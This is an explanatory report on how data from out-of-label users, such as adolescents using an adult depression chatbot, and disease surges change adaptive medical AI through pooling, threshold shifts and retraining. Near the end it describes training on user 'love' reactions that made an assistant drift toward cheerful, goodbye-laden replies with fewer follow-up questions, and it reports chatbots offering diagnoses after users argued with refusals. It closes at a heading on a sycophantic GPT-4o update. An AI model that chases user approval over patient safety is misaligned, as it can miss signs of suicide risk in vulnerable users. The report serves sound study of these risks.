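# How data from out-of-label users and disease surges change adaptive medical AI

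## What counts as an adaptive medical model and an out-of-label user?

Many medical devices now contain artificial intelligence (AI), in the form of a model that a developer has fitted to data such as scans, health records or conversations. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorises each of these devices for a stated condition in stated patients. Those patients are the device's labelled population, defined in a text called the indications for use. The FDA had authorised more than 1,500 AI devices by June 2026, according to *AEGIS* (2026), a paper on overseeing them after sale. A developer can keep improving a model with data from the people who use it. Some of those people may fall outside the labelled population, and their data can change how the next version behaves for patients inside it.

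The FDA's *Generative Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Digital Mental Health Medical Devices* (2025) gives a hypothetical example, a therapy chatbot built on a large language model, which is trained on large amounts of text to produce language. The FDA wrote the paper to brief its Digital Health Advisory Committee for a meeting on 6 November 2025. A healthcare provider prescribes the chatbot, the patient uses it alone at home, and its replies mimic those of a human therapist. It is indicated for major depressive disorder in adults aged 22 and over who are not currently in therapy. At the time of the meeting, the FDA had authorised no AI device for any mental health use.

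Suppose that a 16-year-old starts talking to this chatbot on a parent's phone. She is an out-of-label user, meaning someone outside the labelled population who uses the device or whose data reach it. A 19-year-old is also out of label, though legally an adult, and so is a 40-year-old who already sees a therapist every week, or someone who feels sad but has no diagnosis. The FDA asked its advisory committee about formally extending the device to people aged 21 and under. According to the FDA's *24 Hour Summary of the Digital Health Advisory Committee* (2025), the committee thought developers should build such a device specifically for each age group. In this example, the device has not been extended to the 16-year-old's age group, and the maker may not know that she is using it.

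### Locked, adaptive and continually learning models

The adolescent's use of the chatbot can cause two problems. First, the chatbot may work badly for her because its maker built and tested it for adults. This can happen with any model and need not affect anyone else. The second problem arises only if the maker uses her conversations to change the chatbot, because adults then receive the changed version too. Let f be the released model and g the next version. The harm to the adolescent is measured by how f performs for adolescents compared with adults, and the effect on adults by how g performs for them compared with f. If the model never changes, g is f, so the effect on adults is zero by definition.

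A model that never changes in this way is a locked model. It gives the same result each time it receives the same input, and it does not change with use. Burgon, Sahiner and other FDA scientists point out in *Learning, Potential, and Retention* (2026) that a locked model's performance may still decay over time in a changing clinical environment. For example, the adults who receive the chatbot in 2028 may differ from those in the original trial, even if no adolescent ever opens it.

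The definition fits a chatbot a little awkwardly, because a language model can answer the same message differently each time. The FDA's briefing paper adds that nobody can update a locked model's "parameters or configuration" (parameters are the internal numbers set during training). On that reading, a chatbot is locked if its parameters, instructions and settings stay fixed. Its replies may still vary, but the probability of each possible reply to a given message stays the same.

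An adaptive model changes after release in distinct, numbered versions. Burgon and colleagues list the usual triggers for a new version: a known change in the inputs, an observed fall in performance, a large amount of new training data, or new technology. Out-of-label users can set off the first three without anyone intending it, because they write different messages, may lower the average results, and add to the stock of data. A continually learning model, in the strict sense, updates with each new case or task rather than in versions, so there is no obvious time to test it.

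Definitions of "adaptive model" vary, even inside the FDA. Burgon and colleagues use the term for the versioned kind of continual learning, whereas the FDA's online glossary lists it as a synonym for continual machine learning. The versioned sense is more useful here because most available safeguards require a finished version to examine before it reaches patients.

The FDA's *Proposed Regulatory Framework for Modifications to Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning (AI/ML)-Based Software*, a 2019 discussion paper, splits adaptation into two stages. In the learning stage, the developer works out a change, for example by adding cases to the training database. In the updating stage, the developer deploys the new version, after which the same input may produce a different output. So the 16-year-old's conversations can sit in a database for months, and they would affect adults only after an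 update, if at all.

### How use changes a device

Retraining is the most obvious of several routes by which use can change a model. *The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation and its implications* (2026), a paper on European rules, describes AI systems that keep changing in response to new data, feedback and user interactions. The 2019 discussion paper also mentions adaptation to a local patient population and to a single physician's preferences. For the depression chatbot, five routes are worth separating because they differ in whom they affect.

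| Route | What changes | Who is affected |
|---|---|---|
| Retraining on data from use | The model's parameters | Everyone who receives the new version |
| Recalibration or a moved threshold | How the device turns a score into a probability, or the score at which it acts | Everyone whose device shares the setting |
| Training on user ratings | The parameters, in favour of replies that users rated highly | Everyone who receives the new version |
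| Memory kept for one user | Stored text that the device consults in that user's later conversations | That user, unless the text later enters training |
| Replacement of the underlying general model | The language model on which the maker built the device | Everyone who receives the replacement, whatever data caused it |

Changing an alert threshold can matter a good deal even when the model's parameters stay the same. In a hypothetical case, the chatbot scores each conversation from 0 to 1 for risk of self-harm and alerts the prescriber at 0.30. Teenagers' dramatic figures of speech cause many false alarms, so the maker raises the threshold to 0.40. An adult's conversation that scores 0.35 would have triggered an alert the week before but no longer does. The maker could have kept the 0.30 threshold for the adult by setting a separate one for the accounts that produced the false alarms,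 but only if it knew which accounts those were.

User feedback includes ratings, corrections, continued use and reported symptoms. Ratings affect other users in the same way as retraining does, because the maker uses them to update shared parameters. They are weaker evidence than a clinical assessment, because a high rating shows that the user liked a reply but not whether it helped with the depression.

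Memory is the only route designed to affect one user alone. If the chatbot stores the fact that the 16-year-old's parents are divorcing, that will change her next conversation but not those of adult users. The underlying model can remain locked. However, if the maker later trains on the stored text, or pools it into a collection that the chatbot consults for all patients, one user's history begins to affect the others.

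Replacing the general model differs from the other changes because the cause may lie outside the device. Generative devices often rely on foundation models, which are large general-purpose models that other companies may supply. The FDA's *24 Hour Summary of the Digital Health Advisory Committee* (2024), from an earlier meeting, notes that these models may not themselves be medical devices and may change rapidly. The committee also acknowledged that device makers may have little information about them. If a supplier swaps in a new model, adults may get a different chatbot even if no adolescent has ever used it. A change in the device after adolescents start using it is therefore not by itself evidence that they caused it. An investigator would first have to rule out a change to the supplier's model or to the settings around it.

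### Three ways in which new data can differ

How much an update helps or harms depends partly on how the new data differ from the old. Any such difference is called a distribution shift. Here x stands for the inputs, such as a patient's messages or an X-ray image, and y for the recorded outcome, which is the diagnosis, event or rating that the developer trains the model to predict. P(x) is how often each kind of input occurs, P(y) is how common the outcome is, and P(y|x) is the probability of the outcome given a particular input. The FDA's glossary uses a single term, data drift, for changes in the input data, and lists patient demographics, disease trends and methods of data collection among the causes. This report distinguishes three shifts, using invented examples to illustrate each one.

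In a covariate shift, P(x) changes while P(y|x) stays the same. Adolescents write to the chatbot about exams and parents, in phrases that few adults use, but a given message still indicates the same level of depression. In an outbreak, a hospital short of space takes more chest X-rays at the bedside with portable machines, but a given image still indicates the same diagnosis. These images were scarce in the training data, and a model tends to be least reliable on the kinds of input it rarely saw in training.

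A prevalence shift is a change in P(y) while patients with the condition and patients without it look much as they did before. Suppose the chatbot predicts whether symptoms will worsen within a month, which happens to 10% of its adult users and 20% of its adolescent users. Scores that match the adult rate will be too low for the adolescents. An outbreak can also change how often a model's flags are right. Suppose a model flags 80% of infected patients and wrongly flags 10% of the rest. If 2% of 1,000 patients are infected, it flags 16 infected patients and 98 uninfected ones, so 14% of its flags are right. If the outbreak raises the infected share to 20%, it flags 160 infected patients and 80 uninfected ones, so 67% of its flags are right.

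What a flag implies has changed here, so P(y|x) has moved as well, but it has moved in an orderly way. By Bayes' rule every patient's odds of infection rise by the same factor:

(0.20 / 0.80) ÷ (0.02 / 0.98) ≈ 12

The ranking of patients from least to most likely infected does not change, so the developer only needs to recalibrate the probabilities. The same recalibration would badly overstate the risk at a hospital that the outbreak had not reached.

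Concept shift occurs when P(y|x) changes for reasons that a new prevalence does not explain, so the same input now implies something else about the condition. "I slept until noon" may be a worrying message from a 45-year-old but mean very little from a 16-year-old on a Saturday. An outbreak can cause a similar problem for a model that predicts who will need intensive care within a week. If a new virus is causing the fevers, patients with the same temperature and oxygen level as last year's patients may deteriorate far more often. A single correction factor may not correct the predictions, because the change can be large for some inputs and absent for others.

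Whether a difference counts as concept shift depends on what the device records. If the chatbot receives the user's age, the sleeping message from a 16-year-old and the one from a 45-year-old are two different inputs. The difference is then a covariate shift, because the adult data lacked that combination of message and age, and a model can in principle fit a separate rule to each input. Without the age, the model has to apply one rule to both users, so any change the developer makes for the adolescent also affects the adult. The same problem arises when a teenager uses a parent's account, because the only age on file is the parent's. Real groups of new users will usually bring a mixture of all three shifts.

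### How common adaptation is

Makers of authorised AI devices have rarely reported retraining them. In *Regulating AI Adaptation*, Wu, Wu and colleagues (2024) reviewed FDA documents for 416 devices, with data up to July 2023. Makers had updated 101 of the devices at least once, most often by adding a new prediction task (55 devices). They reported retraining only six devices (1.4% of the total) on new data and changing the target population for five. One of those five was EnsoSleep, whose maker extended its label from patients aged 18 and over to include children, which is how an out-of-label group formally enters the label.

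These figures are now dated, and they were never a clean measure of learning from use. The documents for three of the six retrained devices do not give the amount of data the makers had added, and phrases such as "a larger database" do not show whether any of it came from the device's own users. The true rate of retraining may also be higher, as Wu and colleagues accept, because unspecified changes to the model were reported for another 22 devices.

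The newer counts measure how many devices have permission to change under a predetermined change control plan (PCCP). A PCCP is authorised together with a device and lists future changes the maker may make without a new submission. *Use and public reporting of predetermined change control plans* (Dabek, Bourgeois and colleagues, 2026) found PCCPs for 43 (5.4%) of the 794 AI devices authorised from 2023 to 2025, according to *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* (Eglovitch, 2026). *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* (2025) gives a much higher share for 2024 alone, 28 of 168 devices (16.7%). The shares probably differ partly because the two papers counted different sets of devices, since 794 over three years is about 265 a year, well above 168. In both counts, most new devices have no PCCP, and *AEGIS* still describes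 marketed AI devices as generally locked after authorisation.

A maker can have an authorised plan without having retrained its model. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System for the Non-Invasive Diagnosis* (2026) reports that the maker of Fibresolve, software that helps diagnose a scarring disease of the lungs, did retrain its model under such a plan, keeping the patients in the training and test data separate. The new version had to meet the original's targets for sensitivity and specificity, and the protocol also called for comparing the two versions in subgroups of patients. Because the maker did not need a new submission under the plan, a count based on submissions, like Wu and colleagues', could miss such an update.

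## How well do models built for adults work in adolescents and children?

Many young people already use general-purpose chatbots for the kind of help that the FDA's hypothetical device would offer adults. McBain, Bozick and colleagues (2025), in *Use of Generative AI for Mental Health Advice Among US Adolescents*, surveyed 1,058 Americans aged 12 to 21 in February and March 2025. They found that 13.1%, or about 5.4 million people nationally, had asked a generative AI tool for advice or help when feeling sad, angry or nervous. The share was 22.2% among those aged 18 to 21, though that group had only 147 respondents. Of all those who sought advice, 65.5% did so at least monthly and 92.7% found it somewhat or very helpful.

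The team ran a similar survey of 1,009 people in November 2025. In *AI Chatbot Use and Disclosure for Mental Health Among US Adolescents*, McBain, Cantor and colleagues (2026) report that the share of young people using chatbots for mental health advice had risen to 19.2%, but only 42.8% of these users asked at least monthly. That works out to about 8.2% of all young people, compared with about 8.6% in the earlier survey, so the growth seems to have come from occasional users. Some of it may also come from a change to the question, which now included feeling stressed. In the later survey, 63.3% of users had told nobody that they asked a chatbot for this advice, so their parents and doctors would often not know.

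The two surveys show substantial demand among people under 22, all of whom would be outside the hypothetical device's labelled population, but neither survey measures out-of-label use of a medical device. The FDA had authorised no AI device for mental health at the time, and the researchers did not ask which chatbots people used. A prescription chatbot might attract far fewer adolescents than a free one.

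### Few devices have published tests in children

Makers of authorised AI devices have rarely reported testing them on children. Brewster, Nagy and colleagues (2024), in *US FDA Approval of Pediatric Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning–Enabled Medical Devices*, reviewed the FDA's documents for 876 devices. According to Boston Children's Hospital's *AI-enabled medical devices are burgeoning, but many haven’t been tested in children*, 149 of the devices (17%) had labels that explicitly included children. Of those 149 devices, only 19% had makers who reported using data from children. Another 15% had been validated only on adults, even though their labels included children, and the makers of the remaining 66% did not say. Some of these makers may have tested on children without reporting it, because the FDA does not require them to specify paediatric validation.

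*FDA-Regulated AI-Enabled Medical Devices With Pediatric Indications* (Zapotoczny, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) gives a much lower count. Of 952 devices, 42 (4.4%) had labels that specifically covered ages 0 to 17, and only five devices were exclusively for children. The paper counts another 102 devices separately because their labels mentioned all ages, or adults and children, without giving a range. Adding those devices brings the total to 144, close to the 149 in the other review.

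It is often unclear whether a young patient is out of label. Zapotoczny and colleagues found no mention of age in 565 of the 948 indications for use that they could read. The FDA's device centre defines paediatric patients as those under 22, which matches the hypothetical depression chatbot's lower age limit, but many makers treat 18-year-olds as adults. In *Describing Inconsistencies in Pediatric Labeling of Medical Devices* (Zapotoczny, Snitman and colleagues, 2025), half of 101 high-risk devices that the FDA had reported to Congress as paediatric were labelled for patients aged 18 and over. A 19-year-old may therefore be out of label for the chatbot but in label for most other adult devices.

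### Adult chest X-ray software in younger patients

Two hospitals tested the same adult chest X-ray product, Lunit INSIGHT CXR, on children, and their results can show how its errors change with age. The product scores each possible finding from 0 to 100 and counts any score above 15 as positive, a threshold its maker chose for adults.

Shin, Son and colleagues (2022), in *Diagnostic performance of artificial intelligence approved for adults*, ran the software on 2,273 X-rays of patients aged 0 to 18 in South Korea. It flagged 67.2% of the abnormal X-rays (its sensitivity) and left 91.1% of the normal ones unflagged (its specificity). Most of the errors came from the youngest patients. When the researchers left out children aged two and under and ignored findings of an enlarged heart, sensitivity rose to 86.4% and specificity to 97.9%. Overall accuracy was then 96.9%, about the same as the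 97–99% the maker gives for adults. These figures may be somewhat high, because a single radiologist set the correct answers after seeing the software's results.

*Deep learning for pediatric chest x-ray diagnosis* (Agarwal, Rau and colleagues, 2025) tested the software on 958 children aged 2 to 14 in Germany. The software missed a similar share of disease in both age groups, with a sensitivity of 88.1% at ages 2 to 6 and 86.2% at ages 7 to 14. It raised false alarms for 26% of healthy younger children and about 10% of healthy older ones (specificity of 74% and 90.3%).

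Changing the threshold reduced false alarms but made the software miss more disease. At a threshold of 44.5, which Agarwal and colleagues calculated as the best overall for these children, false alarms fell from 134 to about 58 among the 758 healthy children. The software flagged 160 of the 200 sick children, down from 175. The researchers chose and tested this threshold on the same children, so it would probably do a little worse on new ones.

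A threshold that works for children at one hospital may not suit another. *Performance of adult-trained artificial intelligence models in paediatric imaging* (Laborie, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes a later study by Shin's team, which found that the best thresholds for children were below the adult value of 15: 14 for consolidation (lung tissue filled with fluid or other material), 11 for a collapsed lung and 6 for fluid around the lung. The two studies are not strictly comparable, because these thresholds are each for a single finding, while the earlier study's 44.5 is for any finding. Still, one hospital could not safely have used the other's result to decide whether to raise or lower its threshold.

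The two X-ray studies provide little evidence about adolescents. Agarwal and colleagues set an upper age limit of 14 because the software already had European clearance for older patients, and their older group had a mean age of 10. Shin and colleagues included patients up to 18 but did not report results for adolescents separately.

### Adolescents can resemble adults in one task and not in another

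Laborie and colleagues reviewed 20 studies in which researchers ran adult imaging models on patients under 21 without retraining them. Performance fell in all but two. The table covers four of the tasks. The Dice score measures how much the software's outline overlaps with an expert's, from 0 for no overlap to 1 for a perfect match. The area under the curve (AUC) is the probability that the model scores a randomly chosen diseased case higher than a randomly chosen healthy one, so 0.5 is no better than chance.

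| Task and measure | Age of younger patients | Result in younger patients | Result in adults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outlining lungs on X-rays (Dice) | Under 2 | 0.37 | 0.95 |
| | 2–11 | 0.83 | 0.95 |
| | 11–18 | 0.94 | 0.95 |
| Finding nodules on chest CT scans (sensitivity) | 12–18 | 26–39% | 68–100% |
| Outlining stroke damage on brain scans (Dice, best model) | Children | 0.57 | 0.79 |
| Separating malignant from benign thyroid nodules (AUC) | Under 18 | 0.91–0.93 | 0.92–0.94 |

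The lung outlines improve steadily with age and are almost as good in adolescents as in adults. The nodule results are poor in almost the same age group, so good outlines don't show that lung software in general is safe to use from about age 11. Nodule size seems to explain much of the poor detection. Excluding nodules smaller than the software was designed to find raised its sensitivity in adolescents to 49–68%, depending on the thickness of the scan slices. In another study in the review, nodules averaged 5.4 mm across in children and 11.0 mm in adults. An adolescent's lungs may be nearly adult in shape while the nodules in them are still much smaller than those the software was trained to find.

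Performance held up in some tasks. The thyroid model in the table did about as well in patients under 18 as in adults, in both South Korea and the United States. Software that outlines organs in the head and neck before radiotherapy also showed no significant difference in performance between children and adults. But a different thyroid model, which found about the same share of cancers in children as in adults (87.5% against 87%), correctly identified 36% of benign nodules in children, against 52% in adults. A good result for one model is therefore weak evidence about another, even for the same organ. The comparisons are also rough, because the adult figures for the nodule and thyroid models come from separate studies.

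### Chatbots in conversations with adolescents

The largest test of chatbots with adolescents used simulated users. For *SAFE-Teen*, Mock, Chen and colleagues (2026) had clinicians write 106 scenarios about users aged 13 to 17, on topics such as suicide, medication and attachment to the chatbot. One language model played the teenager, and another graded the replies against 22 safety criteria. Without special instructions, 18 chatbots failed 43.3% of the applicable criteria across 16,271 conversations. The researchers counted a criterion as failed if the chatbot failed it in any version of a scenario, so the failure rate in a single conversation would be lower.

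The researchers then ran another 16,284 conversations with a prompt that gave the user's age range and told the chatbot to put a teenager's safety first. The failure rate fell to 24.9%, and every chatbot improved. Failures involving emotional dependence dropped from 54% to 15%. But the chatbots still failed to respond properly to indirect signs of suicide risk in 52% of cases, the same as before, and failures on self-harm stayed close to 75%. When the simulated teenager argued with a refusal, the chatbots became more likely to offer a mental health diagnosis, by 11.8 percentage points without the prompt and 9.9 with it.

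Mock and colleagues did not run the same scenarios with adult users, so the 43.3% does not measure the gap between adolescents and adults. Chatbots also fall short in *DistressBench* (2026), a set of 718 crisis conversations in which about 71% of the users are adults. The median model met 71.4% of the weighted criteria, compared with 98.7% for replies written by clinicians. Some of the failures with simulated teenagers would therefore probably occur with adults as well. The two tests use different scenarios and scoring, so subtracting one result from the other would not give the gap.

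*The Age of Curiosity Meets the Age of AI* (Arif, Borah and Mihalcea, 2026) provides better evidence that a chatbot's replies depend on whether it has information about the user's age, but it tested language models on questions typical of younger children, aged 7 to 11. Hints that the user was a child raised the scores for child-appropriate replies by 8.6–46.8%, and stating the age raised them by a further 9.9–30.4%. If the same is true for adolescents, the 16-year-old on her parent's account might get worse replies than the same model could have given her if it had her age.

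Results also vary widely between products. *Characteristics and Safety of Consumer Chatbots for Emergent Adolescent Health Concerns* (Brewster, Zahedivash and colleagues, 2025) tested 25 consumer chatbots on three adolescent emergencies: suicidal thoughts, sexual assault and substance use. Paediatricians judged 83.3% of the replies from general assistants appropriate, but only 22.2% of those from companion chatbots, which people use for friendship or romance. The tests date from the first half of 2025 and cover only 75 conversations, so the exact rates may not apply to current models.

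There is less evidence from real adolescents, and it relies on what they report. *Generative Artificial Intelligence Use and Adolescent Mental Health*, a 2026 review, describes a survey of 3,466 US adolescents in which 14.7% said a chatbot had encouraged them to harm themselves. Younger adolescents reported this more often than older ones. The researchers could not check the conversations, and again there is no comparable figure for adults.

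None of this tests a chatbot built and authorised to treat depression. When the FDA's advisers discussed extending the hypothetical device to younger patients, panel member Chevon Rariy pointed out that they had no data on it for children (Craven, 2025, *FDA questions on genAI-enabled chatbots raise concerns from expert panel*).

### Why age changes the results

Some errors occur because normal anatomy changes as a child grows. Radiologists often judge heart size by dividing the width of the heart by the width of the chest. A ratio of up to 60% is normal in a newborn, but the limit in adults is 50%. Shin and colleagues show the X-ray of a three-month-old boy whose heart the software flagged as enlarged, although his ratio of 50% was normal for his age. In a four-month-old girl, the software flagged the thymus, a chest gland that is large in infancy and later shrinks, as disease. These errors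 should become rare by adolescence. Others may last longer, because the bones of the spine can look slightly wedge-shaped in healthy children, and software built for adults does not reliably distinguish this from a mild fracture.

A larger share of a model's flags are also false alarms when a disease is rare, as in the earlier outbreak example. Only 16 of Shin and colleagues' X-rays (0.7%) showed a lung nodule. The software found 15 of them, but 83.5% of its nodule flags were false alarms. So a model can detect a disease equally well in children and adults and still produce mostly false alarms in children.

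Adolescents' wording is a likely cause of chatbot errors. They often mention suicide indirectly, casually or bit by bit, according to the review *AI chatbots and youth suicide risk*. Newer chatbots respond much better than older ones to explicit statements such as "I want to end it", but Common Sense Media (2025) found that they still missed warning signs scattered through a conversation. Mock and colleagues found a similar problem in the reasoning text that some chatbots produce before they reply. In 30% of opening turns, this text mentioned a detail that clinicians had marked as important but did not treat it as a risk. But adults also hint at suicide, and none of these studies measured whether chatbots miss adults' hints less often than adolescents'.

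The same symptom can also mean different things at different ages. Clinicians diagnosing major depression accept persistent irritability in place of low mood in adolescents but not in adults. A chatbot trained on data from adults might therefore treat an irritable 16-year-old as merely annoyed. This is a plausible cause of error, but the chatbot tests above did not isolate its effect.

All the error rates in this section come from fixed models, so they do not show how well a model would work in adults after its maker retrained it on adolescents' data. The thyroid model worked equally well in children and adults, but it could still become worse for adults if its maker retrained it on children's scans labeled with the wrong diagnoses.

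## How can data from new users change a model for everyone?

Retraining on adolescents' data can change a model's results for adults even when every record is correct. In a hypothetical example, the depression chatbot estimates the chance that a user is currently depressed and refers anyone at 25% or above to a clinician. Among users who mention being irritable, 20% of adults and 60% of adolescents are depressed. A model trained only on adults estimates 20% for an irritable user and makes no referral.

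The maker then retrains the model on 1,000 records that mention irritability, 750 from adults and 250 from adolescents. Each group includes 150 people with depression, so 300 of the 1,000 records come from depressed people. The model does not receive the user's age, and nothing else in its inputs separates the two groups, so the estimate that best fits the records is a 30% chance of depression for both groups. Irritable adults are no more likely to be depressed than before, but the new version refers all of them.

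In general, let a be the adolescents' share of the training records that contain a given sign. A model that cannot tell the groups apart learns the weighted average of their rates:

P_pooled = (1 − a) × P_adult + a × P_adolescent

Here the estimate is 0.75 × 20% + 0.25 × 60% = 30%. It reaches the 25% threshold when a is 12.5%, or one record in eight.

Adolescents can make up a much smaller share of all records than of the records that mention irritability. If 30% of adolescents' records mention irritability but only 10% of adults' do, adolescents who supply 10% of all records account for 25% of those that mention irritability. They would reach the threshold of one in eight such records with about 4.5% of all records.

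The new users' share of the training data also depends on how many old records the maker keeps. In *Data Feedback Loops* (2022), Taori and Hashimoto describe the training data after each update as a weighted average of old and new data. If the maker adds 1,000 adolescent records to 7,000 adult ones, the adolescent records make up 12.5% of the data. If the maker keeps only the latest 2,000 adult records, the same 1,000 adolescent records make up 33%.

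The new version is better for the adolescents and worse for the adults. Of every 1,000 irritable adolescents, it refers 600 with depression whom the old version would not have referred. Of every 1,000 irritable adults, it refers 200 who are depressed and 800 who are not. Some of those 200 may benefit, but a 25% threshold implies that the maker thought referral worthwhile only if at least one in four people referred was depressed, and only one in five of these adults is.

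A check of the model's overall accuracy could easily miss the problem. Across the 1,000 training records, the model predicts that 30% of people are depressed, and 30% are. Its estimate is 10 percentage points too high for adults and 30 points too low for adolescents, but these errors cancel out because there are three times as many adults.

With a fixed threshold, a modest change in the estimate can also change the decision for a whole group. Taori and Hashimoto give the example of photographs that could show either a doctor or a nurse. If the training data contain twice as many nurses as doctors, a classifier that always picks the more likely answer will call everyone in these photographs a nurse. Pooling would similarly change the decision for every adult whose only sign of depression is irritability. Adults with several clear symptoms, or with none, are further from the threshold and would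 usually get the same decision as before.

### What changes if the model receives the user's age

The maker can avoid the pooling effect by giving the model each user's age, if the model is flexible enough to use it. Such a model can estimate 20% for irritable adults and 60% for irritable adolescents. Adding more adolescents to the data then does not change the adult figure.

A flexible model here means one that can give the same sign a different weight at different ages. A simpler model might only add a fixed number of percentage points for irritability and another for adolescence. Suppose that 10% of users who do not mention irritability are depressed, whatever their age, and that the four groups (adults and adolescents, irritable or not) are equal in size. The least-squares fit starts from zero and adds 30 points for irritability and 20 for adolescence. The simpler model therefore estimates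 a 30% chance of depression for an irritable adult and refers her, as the model without age did.

The model also needs enough good data from each group. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes a problem with the social chatbots Meta developed for Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. They sometimes replied in English to messages clearly written in Hindi. The model that scored their replies during training gave higher scores to English ones. After the team added training examples aimed at the problem, the failure rate on a difficult test set fell from 75% to 1.5%.

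If some recorded ages are wrong, for example because adolescents use their parents' accounts, the pooling effect returns among the records labelled "adult". Irritable adults would be referred once adolescents accounted for one in eight of the "adult" records that mention irritability. A language model might pick up some clues to age from the wording, but these can also mislead. For example, a 45-year-old teacher who writes about exams could get an estimate closer to the one for adolescents.

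### How realistic is the irritability example?

The diagnostic rules for depression differ by age. SAMHSA's *DSM-5 Changes* (2016), which compares two editions of the American psychiatric manual, lists depressed mood as a criterion and notes that in children and adolescents it "can be irritable mood". Merck Manuals' *Depressive Disorders in Children and Adolescents*, a clinical reference updated in February 2026, likewise describes these disorders as marked by sadness or irritability.

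This difference in the rules may affect few patients. Stringaris, Maughan and colleagues (2013), in *Irritable Mood as a Symptom of Depression in Youth*, used interviews from a study of 1,420 young people in North Carolina. Among those aged 9 to 16 who met the criteria for depression, 58.7% had low mood without irritability, 35.6% had both, and only 5.7% had irritability alone. They concluded that their findings did not support treating irritability as equivalent to low mood. They also cite evidence that about half of adults who have had major depression are irritable. In their own data, about 41% of the depressed young people were irritable.

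These are the shares of depressed people who are irritable, but the chatbot needs the share of irritable people who are depressed. That share also depends on how common depression is and how many people without it are irritable. Stringaris and colleagues found depression in 2.2% of young people in any three-month period. If 10% of the others were irritable (an invented figure), only about 8.5% of irritable young people would be depressed. The share would be higher among users of a depression chatbot, but nothing here shows that it would be 60%, or even higher than in adults.

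If irritability were a weaker sign of depression in adolescents than in adults, pooling their data could cause the chatbot to miss depressed adults. Suppose 30% of irritable adults and 10% of irritable adolescents were depressed. A model trained only on adults would refer irritable users, but once adolescents supplied more than 25% of the records of irritable users, the pooled estimate would fall below the 25% threshold and the referrals would stop. The maker would need to measure these rates in its own users to know which way an update would shift the results for adults.

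### Why a small group can supply much of the feedback

People who use a chatbot heavily, or rate it often, contribute more data than their numbers suggest. Suppose adolescents are 10% of users, send three times as many messages as adults, and rate twice as large a share of the replies. Each adolescent then supplies six times as many ratings as an adult, and the group supplies

(0.10 × 6) ÷ (0.10 × 6 + 0.90 × 1) = 40%

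of all ratings. Counting users would lead the maker to expect 10%.

User feedback can come from a very small part of a chatbot's use. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) studied the heart-shaped "love" reactions that users of Meta's AI assistant can give to a reply. About 0.1% of messages received one, and the reactions were more common in some kinds of conversation, including companionship, recommendations and personal writing.

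The team then built a training set of one million examples in which 10% had a love reaction. Relative to other replies, each loved reply carried about 110 times as much weight as in normal use. Increasing the share of a rare outcome is a common way to help a model learn it, but here it also amplified the preferences of the few people who reacted. Han and colleagues do not report those people's ages, so their results do not show whether young users were overrepresented.

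Makers can limit some of these imbalances when they select data. For example, Nie and colleagues capped each chatbot character at 3% of the sampled conversations and monitored region and language. Their list of the main constraints does not include the user's age.

### Training on new data alone can overwrite earlier knowledge

Pooling means training on the old and new records together. A maker may instead continue training the released model on new records alone, either to save time or because it no longer has the old data. The result can be much worse for adults, because the training no longer includes any adult records to penalize changes that make the model less accurate for them.

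An invented model shows the difference. It starts with an estimate of 20% for irritable users, and each training step on adolescents' records closes one-tenth of the remaining gap to 60%. The estimate is 24% after one step and 27.6% after two, which is above the referral threshold. After ten steps it is about 46%, and with enough training it approaches 60%. If the maker had trained on the 750 adult and 250 adolescent records together, the estimate would have settled at 30% no matter how long the training lasted.

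A model trained on new data can lose some of what it learned earlier, which machine-learning researchers call catastrophic forgetting. Guan, Bates and Zhou (2025) warn in *Keeping Medical AI Healthy* that an updated medical model may become worse at recognising rare conditions or handling particular groups of patients. Giving the model the user's age does not fully prevent this, because its estimates for adults and adolescents usually depend on many of the same parameters. Training on adolescents alone can therefore still change the estimates for adults.

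Guan and colleagues list rehearsal as one remedy, which means including old examples in the new training. Results from Meta suggest that it can work. Nie and colleagues repeatedly trained models to predict which of two replies a person would prefer, each time using all the data collected so far. The first model correctly predicted 72.5% of the preferences in its own batch of data, from September 2024. A model trained three batches later scored 74.2% on that batch, so it had not lost the earlier knowledge. The first model scored only 56–57% on the three later batches, where guessing would give 50%.

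The same team specialised a general language model for social chat, and some of its other abilities declined even though the training data included some of the general model's original examples. By the seventh version, its score had fallen from 68.0% to 50.5% on a test of difficult mathematics and from 86.0% to 66.6% on a programming test. It lost only about four points on a test of general knowledge. This version predates the public launch, so the losses came from specialising the model rather than from a new group of users. Still, they show that an update can improve the behaviour it targets while making other abilities much worse, which a maker will notice only if it keeps testing them.

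### How training on ratings works

A maker can use ratings to change a chatbot in four steps:

1. Users rate some of the replies, for example with a thumbs-up.
2. The maker trains a second model, called a reward model, to predict the rating from the conversation and the reply.
3. The chatbot writes several replies to the same message, and the reward model scores each one.
4. The training process adjusts the chatbot's parameters so that high-scoring replies become more likely.

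The pooling effect occurs in the second step. Suppose a user wants to drop out of treatment, and the chatbot can either agree or gently challenge the idea. In this invented example, 40% of adult raters and 80% of adolescent raters prefer agreement. If adolescents supply 10% of the ratings, agreement wins 44% of comparisons and the reward model scores the challenge higher. If they supply 40%, as in the earlier calculation, agreement wins 56% and scores higher.

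The third and fourth steps can turn this narrow majority into nearly uniform behaviour. Han and colleagues had their chatbot write four replies to each message and trained it on the highest-scoring one. If a chatbot starts out agreeing half the time, at least one of four replies will agree in 15 cases out of 16, and a reward model that consistently scores agreement higher will select an agreeing reply in all of those cases. Adults would also receive agreeing replies, although most of them preferred to be challenged.

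Han and colleagues tested this kind of training on real users. They compared three versions of the assistant that differed only in how much weight the training gave to predicted love reactions, alongside scores for helpfulness and safety. Each version answered at least one million prompts.

| Weight on love reactions | Change in love reactions | Change in helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
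|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

The assistant became more cheerful, and the most heavily optimised version sometimes said goodbye repeatedly for no reason. Users often give a love reaction as they end a conversation. In the training data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to receive one, so training rewarded saying goodbye. Both love-optimised versions also ended their replies with a follow-up question about half as often. That could be a serious fault in a chatbot for depression, where a question may be the only way to find out that someone is thinking about suicide.

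The experiment shows that reactions to about one message in a thousand can change an assistant's replies to people who never react. But the researchers chose how much weight to give those reactions, and the smaller weight caused less damage.

### The sycophantic GPT-4o update

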